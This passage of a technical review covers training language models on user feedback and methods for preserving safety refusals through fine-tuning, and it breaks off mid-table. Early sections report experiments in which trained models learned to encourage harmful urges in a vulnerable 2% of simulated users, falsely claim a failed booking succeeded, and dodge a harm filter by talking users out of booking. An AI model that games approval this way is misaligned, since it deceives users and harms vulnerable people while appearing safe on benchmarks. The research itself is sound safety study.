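Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

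In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. The simulated histories portrayed these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result also held without those descriptions.

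In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that users expose cheating, because users could not tell that the claim was false when they rated it.

Adding safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer while still harming susceptible users. One would expect this from a conflict, because the added examples did not change what those users rewarded.

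Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini veto conversations with harmful answers before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on ordinary benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

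Language models played all the users, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained a simulated therapist once on its highest-rated conversations and found no clear increase in deception when 10 or 20% of users were biased. Their test measured deception in general, so it could have missed behaviour directed at a few users. The GPT-4o episode later confirmed that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a widely used model, but OpenAI did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

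### A live test of user approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on user approval with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could give a message a heart, or Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained Llama-3-70B with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and Love. They kept the helpfulness and safety weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the Love weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

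| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because the reactions are rare, the 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The models' replies became more cheerful, contained about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close the conversation. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes wrote goodbye turn after turn.

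Inaccurate prediction of users' reactions does not explain this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some valid refusals, since users rarely give refusals a Love reaction. Removing such examples with a small safety classifier barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

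### Learning from what users write

Users' written replies contain more information than a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried the same request with some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. They built training pairs from this traffic in two ways.

In the first method, the model rewrites an answer that the user found unsatisfactory, using the user's next message as guidance. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. In the second method, which needs no follow-up message, a language model summarizes the user's preferences from past conversations. The model being trained then writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. Both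 methods then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Jin and colleagues filtered their data heavily. They kept only English prompts from users with 3 to 100 conversations, removed conversations longer than ten turns, and used a language model to find users who gave meaningful feedback. They discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. They also removed pairs in which the rejected answer was short or poor, or one answer scored far above the other, because these often came from unclear prompts.

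Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 32.5% of comparisons against the original ChatGPT answers. After training on rewrites, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it also received a summary of the user's preferences. Without the quality filters, training on rewrites raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, which is much less encouraging for training on unfiltered traffic.

Real users also contributed little to some results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the second method raised the score from 20.9% to 77.9%, but a generic reward model with no information about the users raised it to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from the reward model. User information helped more with personalization, where the win rate was 61.0% instead of 52.7%.

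The training data was fixed, so the experiment did not test whether small harms build up over repeated updates. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's logged answers, which the users had been reacting to, with new ones from Llama. In the rewriting prompt, they sensibly told the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise, but they reported no test of refusals to show whether this worked.

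Some user messages do not justify a lasting change to the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single reply may imply several changes that suit different tasks, or give no reliable basis for any. For example, a user who asks for a shorter email may still want a long report later.

### Separate safety rewards

A separate safety reward lets the developer penalize harmful answers that users like. Han and colleagues provide the best evidence from live use, and it is mixed. Both versions trained on Love reactions had lower safety scores than the baseline, even though all three had the same safety weight. Adding a Love weight of 0.3 raises the total weight from 1.0 to 1.3, which reduces safety's share from 30% to 23%. Every version had a safety reward, so the experiment does not show how much worse the results would have been without one.

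The safety reward also applied only to a separate set of adversarial prompts, while the Love reward applied to prompts from real traffic. A flattering or dangerous answer to an ordinary user could therefore earn a high Love score without receiving a safety score. Scoring the same answer for both would prevent this.

Han and colleagues also suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, though they did not test this. In the invented example, requiring a quality of at least 0.8 rules out the flattering answer no matter how much weight approval has. Williams and colleagues used similar vetoes in their experiment, and the model still produced harmful answers that the judge accepted. A strict threshold is probably safer than a weighted sum, but it can only exclude answers whose faults the judge detects.

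### Limits on each user's influence

Capping the number of conversations from each user stops the most active people from dominating the data and makes deliberate abuse harder. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that malicious feedback from ordinary users can change what a model states as fact while its benchmark scores hold steady.

Jin and colleagues excluded users with more than 100 conversations, mainly because such accounts often belonged to automated programs. They also found that training on data from 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from only ten. This suggests that capping the data from each user doesn't have to reduce quality when there are plenty of users, although the experiment included no malicious ones.

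Caps do not help with preferences that many people share, such as a liking for flattery. They also would not have prevented the targeting in the therapy simulation if the susceptible 2% were thousands of different people. They cannot protect a personal adapter, because one user supplies all of its feedback. Williams and colleagues expected the effects they found to be worse in models trained for individual users.

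### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed signals give users time to find out whether an answer was any good. The user whose booking failed would probably rate the answer differently at the airport. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Cursor used a delayed signal to evaluate Composer 1.5 by measuring how often edits stayed in users' code. The company currently gets feedback within an hour of most edits, and expects less frequent but clearer feedback as its agents take on longer tasks that users judge as a whole.

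There is little direct evidence that rewarding later outcomes instead of immediate reactions makes models safer. Han and colleagues found that when the share of messages with Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day, the odds that the user was still active 8 to 14 days later were 8% higher. Love reactions, which had produced the goodbyes, predicted retention better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the other two reactions they studied. People may also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it, so rewarding retention could worsen the problem in the therapy simulation. It is safer to reward outcomes that someone can check, such as whether the ticket exists or whether the code still passes its tests a month later.

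A late reward also provides little information about individual mistakes. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model, on that turn only, towards the probabilities it produced with the hint. A developer could use a delayed reward to judge the whole task and hints to correct mistakes that barely affect the outcome.

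## Limiting how far the weights move

Better data and rewards are not enough, because training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Regularization limits how an update can change the model, whatever the examples contain. A developer would probably start by adding a penalty to the loss, which takes little new code, and then try methods that alter the gradient, the adapter or the finished update.

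### Elastic weight consolidation

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between each weight and its old value. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried this on a network that learned to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network forgot less but could not learn the second task properly, because the penalty held the weights that the first task hardly used as tightly as those it depended on.

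Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), gives each weight a penalty in proportion to its importance:

loss = new-task loss + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i is its importance to the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for weights that are more important or have moved farther. To find F_i, the developer computes the gradient of the log probability of each old-task answer, squares its i-th entry and averages over the examples. These averages are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the old loss, they approximate how steeply that loss would rise if each weight moved alone.

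Suppose a model has two weights, both with an old value of 0, whose importances F are 1 and 0.01. The new task's loss is lowest when both weights equal 1, and it has a curvature of 1 in each weight. With λ = 10, each weight settles where the pull of the new task, 1 − θ, equals the pull of the penalty, 10Fθ, so θ = 1/(1 + 10F). The weight with importance 1 moves only to 0.09, while the one with importance 0.01 moves to 0.91. The table compares this with no penalty and with an equal penalty that uses the average importance for both weights.

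| Penalty | Final weights | New-task loss (1 before training) | Old-task loss (0 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.505 |
| Equal | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.014 |
| EWC | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.008 |

EWC does better than the equal penalty on both tasks here because it mostly changes weights that have little effect on the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used EWC on an agent that learned ten Atari games in turn. The agent learned to play several of the games with EWC, but never more than one without it.

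To protect refusals, a developer would compute the importances on safety examples and use the reference model's weights as the old values. Both can stay fixed through many updates, so the penalty always pulls the weights towards the tested version. The method stores two extra numbers per weight.

EWC's main weakness is that its diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the safety loss depends only on the sum of two weights, as ½(θ₁ + θ₂)². Each weight has an importance of 1. If both rise from 0 to 0.5, the true loss is 0.5, but the diagonal estimate is 0.25. If a hundred such weights moved together, the estimate would be a hundred times too low. If one weight rises from 0 and the other falls by the same amount, the true loss stays at zero, but EWC still penalizes the change.

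### Learning without Forgetting

EWC restrains the weights, but the developer cares about the model's behaviour. In *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF), Li and Hoiem (2016) instead penalized changes in an image classifier's outputs. Before training, they ran the old network on the new task's images and recorded its probabilities for the old labels. They then trained on the new labels while penalizing departures from the recorded probabilities.

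The penalty first takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the less likely labels count for more. Other reasonable ways of comparing the outputs worked about as well.

*Unforgotten Safety* adapted the method to language models by comparing activations in the last layer:

loss = task loss + β · average of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

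where h(x) is the updated model's activations on the user data x, h_safe(x) is the safety-trained model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The method requires no stored examples, which is convenient for a developer who cannot keep old data for privacy reasons.

The drawback of this penalty is that it compares the two models only on what users send. Li and Hoiem warned that images from a new task may represent the old task poorly. If the traffic contains hardly any dangerous requests, the penalty protects refusals only indirectly, by preserving the model's other behaviour. Luo and colleagues made the same criticism of the KL law.

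### Projecting the gradient

A developer who has some stored safety examples can check every step against them. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), an older method, keeps examples of each earlier task and corrects any step that would raise the loss on one of them. This means solving a small optimization problem at each step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, made it much faster by checking only the average loss over all the stored examples. If the gradient product g · s is negative, A-GEM replaces the task gradient g with

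g′ = g − [(g · s)/(s · s)] s

where s is the gradient on a random batch of stored examples. Otherwise it leaves g unchanged.

In the two-weight example, with g = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 2), the fraction in brackets is −1/5, so the correction adds one fifth of s to g, which gives (2.8, 1.4). The product of this new gradient with s is −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, so to a first approximation the step no longer changes the safety loss. With a step size of 0.1, the task loss falls by about 0.98 instead of 1.

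Projection loses a share of progress equal to the square of the cosine between the gradients, which is 2% here. At the cosine of −0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured on entirely harmful data, the loss would still be only 2.6%. Projection therefore sacrifices little task performance, but it also preserves almost all of the progress on harmful examples.

Averaging saves time at some risk to rare behaviours. Suppose a step would raise the loss on stored refusals by 0.1 and lower the loss on an equal number of stored translations by 0.3. GEM would correct the step, while A-GEM would allow it because the average loss falls. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM gives the better guarantee for the worst-affected task. A developer using A-GEM for safety should fill the buffer with safety examples only, or give refusals their own constraint.

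SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues, uses the same projection and then adds the safety gradient to the result. In the two-weight example with equal weighting, the combined gradient is (1.8, 3.4), and a step lowers the task loss by 0.88 and also lowers the safety loss by about 0.5. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the reference model and the current one on prompts from a trusted safety set. Matching the reference model's full probabilities gives the current model more information per example than imitating a written refusal. When trained with only ten safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of harmful prompts with the KL loss and 31.5% with SFT on refusals.

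Across five fine-tuning datasets with 5 to 25% harmful examples, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers an average of 4.0% of the time with SafeGrad and 49.4% with ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on the user's task, classifying film reviews, was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with SFT. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time (memory multiplied by hours) as SFT. Without the KL loss, it used twice as much as SFT, but 11.7% of the model's answers were unsafe when 20% of the examples were harmful, compared with 4.4% for the full method.

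These results don't show how much the projection itself contributes. Without it, the combined gradient in the two-weight example would be (2, 3), which lowers the safety loss by 0.4, almost as much as with the projection. SafeGrad also uses a separate batch of safety examples at every step, whereas only one in eleven examples was a safety example in the mixing method it outperformed. Some of SafeGrad's advantage may come from this greater emphasis on safety examples.

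### Orthogonal adapters

Projection has to be repeated at every step. Orthogonal low-rank adaptation (O-LoRA) instead gives each update its own adapter and keeps the adapters out of each other's way. An adapter adds AB to a weight matrix, where A has one column for each unit of rank. The columns of A are the only directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, freeze the earlier adapters and train the new one with a penalty on the overlap:

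loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖A_iᵀ A_new‖²

The sum runs over the earlier adapters, and each term is zero when every column of the new A is perpendicular to every column of that earlier adapter's A. After training, the developer can merge all the adapters into the model, so running it takes no more compute or memory than before.

O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and makes the adapters perpendicular to each other. When T5-large, an older language model, learned a series of text-classification tasks, its average accuracy at the end was 43.7% with one shared adapter, 66.4% with a new adapter for each task and 75.8% with O-LoRA. Training on all the tasks together gave 80.0%. Using separate adapters accounted for about 70% of O-LoRA's gain over the shared adapter, and making them perpendicular accounted for the rest. O-LoRA also preserved more general knowledge than an ordinary adapter in a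 LLaMA-7B model that had first trained on Alpaca. The model's MMLU score fell from 37.5% to 33.6% with O-LoRA and to 23.3% with the ordinary adapter.

The method does little to protect refusals, because it protects only the directions used by earlier adapters, and a model normally learns to refuse before the first adapter exists. A developer could do the safety training in an adapter and make later ones perpendicular to it, but this would not protect anything the original weights contribute to refusals.

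Frequent updates would also use up the available directions. A layer with 4,096 outputs has room for 256 mutually perpendicular adapters of rank 16. With an update every five hours, they would run out in about 53 days. After that, new adapters would have to overlap with earlier ones, though the penalty would not stop training.

### Projection after training

Safe LoRA makes its correction once the adapter is finished, so a developer can apply it to an update that has already failed a safety test. Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, call it a one-line patch. For each weight matrix, it computes V, the safety-trained weights minus those of the pretrained model, and from this

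P = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. If the adapter's change ΔW and its projected version PΔW point in sufficiently different directions, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW. A threshold τ on their cosine decides this, and at τ = 1 the method projects every matrix.

V is meant to span the directions that safety training used, so an update confined to them should do less harm. However, V usually contains everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation. The formula also scales the update along each direction according to how far the earlier training moved the weights that way, so it nearly deletes the update where they moved little.

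Hsu and colleagues reported that Safe LoRA kept models about as safe as they were originally, even after training on purely malicious data, but it did less well in later tests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, attack success rates (ASR) with Safe LoRA were 24 to 72% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA after training models on three tasks with harmless data. With τ = 0.5, it lowered Llama-3-8B's mean ASR from 38.3% to 20.3%, but raised its refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones from 11.1% to 43.7%.

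The original Llama had an ASR of 5.8% and an over-refusal rate of 72.4%. Safe LoRA therefore moved both measures slightly more than halfway back to the original model, as would be expected if it had simply undone part of the update. On Mistral, the same threshold did not help. ASR was 72.4% with projection and 69.6% without it. In one Mistral run, raising τ from 0.5 to 1 lowered ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test whether the projected models could still do their new tasks, so this drop might also have come from undoing the update.

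### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combined several of these ideas to protect a model through a series of updates. Their April 2026 method works as follows:

1. Find the safety directions. Take 500 examples that pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each layer, compute the gradient of each answer's log probability with respect to the adapter weights, multiply every entry by every other, and average the results over the examples. This gives a Fisher matrix that includes interactions. Keep the eigenvectors (the matrix's principal directions) that account for 90% of its total.
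2. Project the task gradient away from these directions at every step. In layers that matter less for safety, put part of the removed component back.
3. Add a KL anchor, a small penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the safety examples. Its gradient bypasses the projection.
4. After each domain, test the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If its refusal rate is below 95% of the original, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and current data, and repeat once if necessary.
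5. Recompute the safety directions and merge them with the old ones.

The projection in step 2 is g′ = g − V Vᵀ g, where V is now the matrix of safety directions. Unlike A-GEM, this projection removes movement along these directions whether that movement would raise or lower the safety loss.

The Fisher matrix can also detect a risk to safety that the average gradient misses. Suppose two safety examples have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They average to zero, so A-GEM would leave every step unchanged. Their squares do not cancel, so the Fisher matrix shows that the first weight matters. This is useful when the reference model is near a minimum of its safety loss, where the average gradient is close to zero. About eight directions accounted for 90% of the total in a single matrix with 131,072 adapter weights. The Fisher matrix treats each layer separately, so it misses interactions between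 layers.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in that order, with three passes over 5,000 examples of each. The table gives averages over five runs. The safety score averages three percentages: refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and freedom from social bias on the BBQ benchmark.

| Method | Safety | Domain tasks | General knowledge (MMLU) |
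|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

SafeAnchor kept 93% of the original safety score and scored 1.3 points lower on the domain tasks than ordinary training. On Mistral-7B, safety fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary training. EWC and O-LoRA, which were designed to preserve task performance, helped least. Mixing in safety data beat every other method except SafeGrad and SafeAnchor, and it lowered domain-task scores less than SafeGrad did.

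Most of SafeAnchor's improvement came from the projection. A version that completely removed the part of the gradient along the safety directions, with no anchor or replay, scored 79.6 on safety but only 58.3 on the domain tasks. Restoring some of what was removed raised these scores to 82.4 and 60.8. The gain in safety is odd, because the change allows more movement along the safety directions. The anchor then added 1.3 points of safety and the replay 1.5. When the researchers computed the safety directions just once, at the start, the full method scored only 80.1 on safety, so the directions evidently shift during training.

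The safety score does not measure over-refusal. SafeAnchor's examples include harmless prompts with helpful answers, which should discourage needless refusals, and it scored slightly higher than ordinary training on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. But a model can do well in ordinary conversation and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Safe LoRA's projection lowered ASR on Llama-3 but also raised over-refusal, so a developer should measure both before adopting SafeAnchor. SafeGrad's published tests did not measure over-refusal either, only unsafe answers and task accuracy.

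The projection made each training step 17.8% slower, and the whole process took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA training. This slowdown is small for a method that computes a second gradient for the anchor at every step. SafeGrad's much higher figure includes memory as well as time, so the two are not directly comparable, and developers would need to measure the overhead on their own model.

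### Losses over many updates

SafeAnchor slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. The safety score fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2 over the three domains, then to 83.4 and 81.6 when Guo, Wu and Yiu added finance and science. With ordinary training, it had fallen to 24.9 after all five domains. If the score kept falling by two points per update with SafeAnchor, it would take about 24 updates to fall as far as it did in three with ordinary training, or five days at one update every five hours. The real decline could be far slower, because an online update may change a model much less than three passes over a new domain.

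One reason for the drift may be that the KL anchor compares each version with the one before it. Whatever the model loses in one update then becomes part of the target for the next. Anchoring to the reference model would avoid this.

The replay test uses the original refusal rate, but it triggered additional training only three times in the 15 domain updates. Each time, the score rose by two to three points. The overall safety score still ended below 95% of its starting value. A test based only on refusals can miss such a drop if the loss is in truthfulness or bias.

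The order of the domains made little difference. Across all six orders, safety ended between 83.9 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor and between 40.5 and 44.9 with ordinary training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a wide range, but they used different tasks and measured only harmful answers. The safety score here averages three benchmarks, which can hide large differences in one of them.

### When steps are too large

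Projection leaves the safety loss unchanged only to first order, meaning for very small steps. If the safety loss in the two-weight example has a curvature of 1 in each direction, the projected step of (−0.28, −0.14) still raises it by ½(0.28² + 0.14²), or about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the original step. Ten steps of a tenth the size would add only about 0.005 in total if the developer recomputed the safety gradient each time. Smaller steps are safer, but they need more computation for the same amount of learning.

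The optimizer can also change the projected gradient so that it is no longer orthogonal to the safety gradient. SafeGrad and SafeAnchor both trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. At the start of training, AdamW would turn the projected gradient (2.8, 1.4) into a step of about (1, 1), whose dot product with the safety gradient (−1, 2) is 1 instead of 0. This change helps safety, but it would harm safety if the signs of the task gradient were reversed. A developer can avoid this problem by projecting the optimizer's proposed step.

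SafeGrad held unsafe answers to about 4% in its own tests, but its safety score fell 24 points over three harmless domains in the SafeAnchor comparison. Step size may help explain the difference, because the SafeAnchor comparison used a learning rate 20 times higher. It also used more data. The measured cosine between the task and safety gradients on harmless data was slightly positive, at 0.02, so SafeGrad's projection would often have had no conflict to remove.

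### When traffic contradicts safety training

None of these methods can resolve a direct conflict between user traffic and safety training. If the task gradient is (1, −2), the exact opposite of the safety gradient, projection reduces it to (0, 0) and the model learns nothing from the example. That is the right result when a user asks for malware, but not when a pharmacist asks about a lethal dose and shows that the model was wrong to refuse.

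The gradient from users' harmful requests rarely points exactly opposite to the gradient from the stored requests, because the requests differ. Most of the harmful gradient therefore survives projection. In *Unforgotten Safety*, A-GEM kept the attack success rate below 2% on harmless data, but the rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% when 10% of the examples were harmful.

LwF failed more abruptly, with its ASR on school mathematics rising from 2.7% with 10% harmful data to 55.6% with 20%. For a harmful prompt, the penalty pushes the model towards the activations that precede a refusal, while the task loss pushes it towards the harmful answer. A moderate increase in harmful data may be enough for the task loss to outweigh the penalty.

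SafeGrad performed best, with 4.2% unsafe answers when a quarter of the data was harmful. However, Yi and colleagues took the harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test prompts from versions of the same dataset, so the safety examples covered the kinds of harm that the test measured. Real traffic could contain a kind of harmful request that the developer did not anticipate, and neither the projection nor the KL loss would directly protect the model's refusals of it.

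## Replaying old examples alongside new ones

The most direct way to preserve a behaviour is to keep training it by replaying stored examples during each update. In the SafeAnchor comparison, even plain replay with 10% safety data beat most of the weight constraints. The results depend heavily on what the stored examples train the model to do, and some kinds of replay make a model refuse far too often.

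### Three replay losses

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe three common methods with one formula:

loss = CE(task examples) + β · CE(stored examples) + α · MSE(current logits, stored logits)

CE is cross-entropy, the SFT loss averaged over tokens. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of logits.

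- Experience replay (ER) sets β = 1 and α = 0, so the model keeps training on the stored answers.
- Dark experience replay (DER) sets β = 0 and α = 1, so the model learns to reproduce an earlier model's logits on the stored examples. This is logit distillation.
- DER++ sets both to 1.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER and DER++ for image classifiers. DER replays old examples with the network's stored logits instead of their labels. Logits carry more information than a label because they show, for instance, that the old network gave some weight to 3 when classifying a 2. DER++ also trains on the labels, in case the logits were stored when the network was biased towards its latest task.

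ER and DER affect refusals differently. Suppose a stored request is dangerous and an answer can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The reference model gives them logits of 3 and 1, or probabilities of 88% and 12%. An update then moves both logits to 2, so each has a probability of 50%. Both methods raise the probability of "Sorry" again, but DER stops at 88%, where the logits match the reference model's, while ER continues towards 100%. If the reference model had favoured "Sure", DER would train the model to comply, while ER would still train it to refuse.

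Storing logits takes a lot of space. Llama-3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so the logits for 500 answers of 200 tokens each take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per logit. A developer can avoid storing them by running the reference model during training.

### How much weight replay needs

In the two-weight model, the safety loss stopped rising once safety examples carried one sixth of the weight. The combined gradient is then 5/6 × (3, 1) + 1/6 × (−1, 2) = (2.33, 1.17). In general, the share needed to stop the rise, to first order, is

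p = c / (s · s + c), where c = −g · s

Here c is 1 and s · s is 5. The combined gradient points in the same direction as A-GEM's projected gradient, (2.8, 1.4), and is five sixths as long. A-GEM in effect recalculates the share at every step, while replay usually keeps it fixed. A fixed share is too small when the conflict grows, and when there is no conflict, the model trains on refusals it doesn't need.

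With a smaller share of replayed safety examples, the safety loss rises further before it settles. If the task gradient stays the same and the safety gradient grows longer as the model becomes less safe, the safety gradient must become twice as long with a share of one eleventh as with one sixth before the two effects balance. If the safety loss is quadratic, it is then four times as high.

Replayed examples' share of the weight in the loss can differ greatly from their share of the training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored examples with 5,000 task examples, so one example in eleven was replayed. But they averaged the task and replay losses separately within each batch, so a single stored example could count as much as all the task examples in its batch combined.

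Long training on new data alone can erase an old behaviour even when the model has the capacity to keep it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for supervised fine-tuning on a simplified model that blends an old and a new behaviour. The loss on new data is lowest when the old behaviour has disappeared, and replay changes this only if old examples enter the training data.

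### Six methods on the same update

*Unforgotten Safety* compared replay with other continual-learning methods on pretrained models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained a rank-8 adapter for three passes on one task: 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 sentences from film reviews (SST2) or 10,000 Python exercises. The methods with a buffer stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data.

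Refresh Learning replays stored examples, but takes a small "unlearning" step before each training step, meant to remove unimportant details. MagMax trains without protection and merges the results afterwards. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes made by safety training and task training.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on harmless data, as percentages. ASR is the average over three benchmarks.

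| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: accuracy | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
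| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

The three methods with a buffer kept ASR below 2% on every task. EWC left ASR at 44.8% after training on mathematics and lost more than half of the model's coding accuracy. On harmless data, A-GEM looks slightly better than DER because it was almost as safe and learned reviews and code as well as ordinary training did. The mathematics test had 500 problems and a standard error of about two points, so the small differences in that column could be due to chance.

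### When some of the data is harmful

The ranking changed when the researchers replaced part of the task data with harmful requests and answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on mathematics. Lisa is an existing defence that also trains on stored safety data.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
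| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | not tested | not tested |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

DER performed best, and its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 20% or more. With 10% harmful data, its ASR was 5.9% on reviews and 1.7% on code. Mixing written safety examples into the task data, which is close to ER, gave an ASR of 5.8% on mathematics, 6.4% on reviews and 7.2% on code. Distillation therefore helped somewhat on mathematics and code but made little difference on reviews. DER also worked on other models, with an ASR of 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, compared with about 80% for ordinary training on each.

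DER avoids LwF's conflict between two targets for the same prompt by applying its safety target to separate, stored prompts, so the model can fit both sets of examples to some extent. LwF's published ASR is identical with 0% and 10% harmful data on all three tasks. This is unlikely to happen by chance and could be a reporting error, so LwF's collapse may begin earlier than the table shows.

Models trained with DER were safer than those given ordinary training, but they refused more harmless requests. In the runs with 10% harmful data, they refused 14.4% of harmless requests after training on mathematics, 8.9% after reviews and 16.1% after code, compared with about 1% for ordinary training. The rate was between 8.5% and 23.5% with Lisa, and at most 3.0% with LwF. *Unforgotten Safety* does not report how often the safety-trained model refused harmless requests before it learned a task, so DER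 may have caused these refusals or only preserved them.

### Written refusals or the reference model's outputs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two replay terms separately and together on their three-task sequences. Their buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, all of which the reference model already handled correctly. The logits came from the reference model and stayed fixed through all three rounds. The table shows final percentages, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest are sets of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

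| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
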